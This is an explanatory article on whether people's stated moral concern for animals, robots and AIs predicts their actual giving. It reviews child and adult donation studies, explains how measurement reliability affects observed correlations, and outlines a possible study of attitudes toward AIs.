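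The correlation of 0.27 is not much lower than the correlation between solidarity and another questionnaire. Five months after the first survey, participants also marked which animals on a list they felt morally obliged to show concern for, and the number they marked correlated with solidarity at 0.32.

But the $100 was imaginary, and more than half of the original participants did not return for the second survey. Solidarity is also closer to liking animals than to believing they matter morally, and Caviola and Capraro found that the two can differ.

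### Stickers for other children

*The developmental origins of moral concern* (Neldner, Crimston and colleagues, 2018) found a much weaker connection among children. At a science museum, 151 children aged 4 to 10 sorted 24 pictures into three circles on a mat, for things they cared about a lot, a little or not at all. The pictures included family members, sick children, cats, trees and plates. The task was a children's version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale.

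Each child then received six stickers and could put any number in a box for children who would come later and might not get any. The experimenter covered her eyes while the child decided. These are the correlations between concern and giving, adjusted for age:

| Average concern for | Correlation with stickers given |
|---|---|
| All 24 entities | 0.089 |
| Humans, excluding villains | 0.170 |
| People in need | 0.114 |
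| Other forms of life | 0.024 |

Only the correlation for humans was statistically significant, and only just (*p* = 0.042). The researchers tested several correlations, so this one could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, concern for humans explained less than 3% of the variation in giving. Age explained about 20%, with older children giving more. Girls expressed more concern than boys but gave slightly fewer stickers (2.30 against 2.78), a difference that could also be due to chance.

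Children could give stickers only to other children. A child who cares deeply about cats and trees has no reason to give more stickers to a stranger, so the figure of 0.024 doesn't show that concern for animals has no effect on behaviour. A test of that would have to let children help an animal. The study is even less informative about AIs, because none of the 12 picture categories covered robots or AIs.

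The age difference also does not necessarily mean that older children cared more, since their overall level of concern was about the same as younger children's. Neldner and colleagues cite research showing that children understand rules about sharing from age four but do not share equally until about eight. A young child may therefore know that she should share, and perhaps care about the other children, but want the stickers more.

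### Tokens for a robot

In the token game by Reinecke and colleagues, the 151 children, aged 5 to 10, decided separately how many tokens to give to the boy, the humanoid robot, the toy bear and the rock. They had four tokens for each decision, and giving any away left them with less to spend on a prize. They also rated how well each recipient could tell right from wrong and control itself (agency), and whether it could feel hunger and fear (experience).

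The researchers expected the boy to receive the most tokens, followed by the robot and then the bear and the rock. They compared every pair of recipients using a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when there are many comparisons. Only two of the six differences remained significant. Children gave more to the boy than to the rock, and more to the robot than to the rock.

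Gifts to the robot did not differ reliably from gifts to the boy or the toy bear, but this doesn't show that children cared about all three equally. In the earlier experiment, other children judged whether it was "okay" to push or insult each of them. They found it somewhat more acceptable to mistreat the robot than the boy, and much more acceptable to mistreat the bear.

Children gave more tokens to recipients to which they attributed more of a mind. The coefficients were small, at 0.11 for agency and 0.12 for experience, and the data were compatible with values close to zero for both. They appear to be in tokens per point on a scale from 0 to 3. If so, a child who thought that a recipient had the greatest possible agency and experience would give about 0.7 tokens more than a child who thought it had none:

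3 × 0.11 + 3 × 0.12 = 0.69.

The experiment found that children who believed a recipient had more of a mind were slightly more generous to it. It can't show whether children's moral attitudes predict giving, because those who gave tokens did not also say whether it was wrong to mistreat a robot.

Some children gave tokens even to the rock, so some of that generosity had little to do with the recipients. These children may have been pretending, or they may have shared because an experimenter was watching. Neldner's experimenter, by contrast, covered her eyes. The amount given to the rock is therefore a better baseline than zero for judging how much children wanted to benefit the robot.

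It is also unclear whether adults would behave the same way. The researchers planned to repeat the token game with adults but did not. The 156 adults in another of their experiments only made judgments. On average, they thought mistreatment hurt a robot about as much as a toy bear (0.76 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 3).

Older children gave less to the robot, relative to the boy, than younger children did. Adults might give even less, but they also have more reason to ask what use a robot would have for a token.

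### Matching the attitude to the act

A real attitude can fail to predict a gift if the attitude and the gift concern different things. The donation study compared speciesism, the view that some species count for more than others, with how participants divided points between species. The sticker study compared children's concern for everything from relatives to trees with their generosity to other children. As one would expect, attitudes and giving were more strongly connected in the donation study.

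The study of speciesism also measured empathic concern, the tendency to feel for others who are in trouble. People with more of it were less speciesist on average, but it did not significantly predict how people divided points between humans and animals. The students who chose the homeless shelters had more empathic concern than those who chose the chimpanzees. Empathic people presumably feel for both humans and animals, so a measure of empathy can't show which they will choose.

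Real donations can also differ by recipient. The veterinary students studied by Palma and colleagues gave more of their own money to animals than other students did, but not significantly more to humans. The researchers would have missed this difference if they had measured only gifts to humans. However, choosing to work with animals, as these students had, is different from agreeing with statements in a questionnaire.

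A measure of the whole moral circle may better predict help that goes beyond the usual recipients. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* compared two groups of unusually altruistic people with ordinary people and found that both altruistic groups had wider moral circles. But a wide circle predicted people's attitudes and judgments about altruism more consistently than it predicted their behaviour.

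Attitude questions also have to involve the same level of sacrifice as the behavior they are meant to predict. A person can sincerely believe that pigs matter as much as dogs but not enough to give up bacon. The speciesism questionnaire measures how people value animals compared with humans, not how much of their own comfort they would sacrifice for either, so someone who values the two equally may give nothing to either.

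Even when an attitude concerns the same group that a charity helps, it won't correlate perfectly with giving, because other things also affect how much people give. Suppose that gifts to a charity for AIs depend on four things: concern for AIs, spare money, trust in the charity and a wish to look generous. If the four are unrelated to one another and equally important, concern explains a quarter of the variation in gifts, so its correlation with giving is the square root of a quarter, or 0.5. If the charity helps children instead, concern for AIs no longer affects giving and the correlation falls to zero.

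### How unreliable measures hide a connection

A correlation can also be low because researchers measure the attitude or the gift badly. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between people. The rest comes from passing influences such as mood, distraction or a misread question. Researchers often estimate reliability by testing people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. Caviola and colleagues did this and found a correlation of 0.88.

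If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the correlation that researchers observe is

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Suppose that the true correlation between an attitude and giving is 0.5, and that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.88. A single gift is probably much less reliable, since it depends on one decision made in a few seconds. If its reliability is 0.4, a figure assumed here for illustration, researchers will observe

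0.5 × √(0.88 × 0.4) ≈ 0.30.

The result depends heavily on that assumption:

| Reliability of the gift | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |

Six questions about speciesism are more reliable than one because their errors partly cancel out, and several gifts are more reliable than one for the same reason. By the standard formula for combining measurements, if each gift had a reliability of 0.4, the average of five would have a reliability of 0.77. The observed correlation would rise from 0.30 to 0.41 without any change in attitudes or behaviour. Such averaging may be one reason why vegetarianism, which reflects thousands of meals, is so strongly related to speciesism.

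Some single choices may have a reliability even lower than 0.4. In Bostyn's experiment with real shocks, participants' first decision did not help predict their second, and a questionnaire could hardly have predicted it better. But participants who changed their decision to be fair may have had the same attitude both times.

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate a true correlation. Solidarity with animals had a reliability of 0.79 over five months, and its correlation with the imaginary donations was 0.27 in absolute value. The true correlation would be 0.48 if the donations had a reliability of 0.4, and 0.34 if they had a reliability of 0.8.

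However, unreliable measurement does not explain the weakest results well. In the sticker study, the correlation between concern for other forms of life and giving was 0.024. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.4 would raise it only to about 0.04. A true correlation can't be much larger than the observed one unless the measures are extremely unreliable or the sample is unusual. The mismatch between concern for animals and giving to humans is a better explanation.

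Errors can also make a correlation too high. The formula assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated, but a wish to look kind can inflate both the rating and the gift. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that students who had just filled in the questionnaire may have wanted to act consistently with it. This could have raised their correlations, while the unreliability of a single choice could have lowered them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

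### From animals to AIs

Stated attitudes toward animals predict giving to some extent. Adults who say that animals count for less give them a smaller share when dividing money between animals and humans, and solidarity with animals predicts how people divide imaginary money five months later. These results are good evidence that the questionnaires measure something about people's priorities, but much weaker evidence that they predict how much of their own money people will give up, because the donations cost participants nothing.

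Attitudes to AIs may predict giving less well. Most people say that current AIs deserve little concern, and a questionnaire can't predict differences in giving if everyone answers the same way. Even when answers do vary, a narrow range can greatly weaken the correlation. If attitudes in a sample vary only half as much as in the group where their correlation with giving was 0.5, the correlation falls to about 0.28.

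People's attitudes to AIs may also be less stable than their attitudes to animals. Many have never considered what a digital mind might deserve, though they have known dogs and pigs since childhood. In the study of digital humans, a short conversation with GPT-4o raised participants' ratings. If such attitudes often change within weeks, a questionnaire will be a poor predictor of later giving.

People who care about AIs may also see no use in sending them money. The AI Harm Game avoids this problem, but *Moral Concern for AI* links harming the chatbot to selfishness and psychopathy, which are not attitudes to AIs. Participants' answers to questions about what AIs deserve would measure those attitudes more directly.

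Researchers could ask those questions several weeks before the game, so that participants would be less likely to connect the two. Playing many rounds with different bonuses would give a more reliable measure than three rounds at five cents each. It would also help to recruit people who disagree about AIs, including some who are convinced that AIs can suffer and some who are sure that they can't.

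The study would need about 85 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. It would need about 270 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17, the size found between children's concern for humans and their gifts of stickers. A smaller study could easily miss a correlation even if people who say they care about AIs do treat them better.
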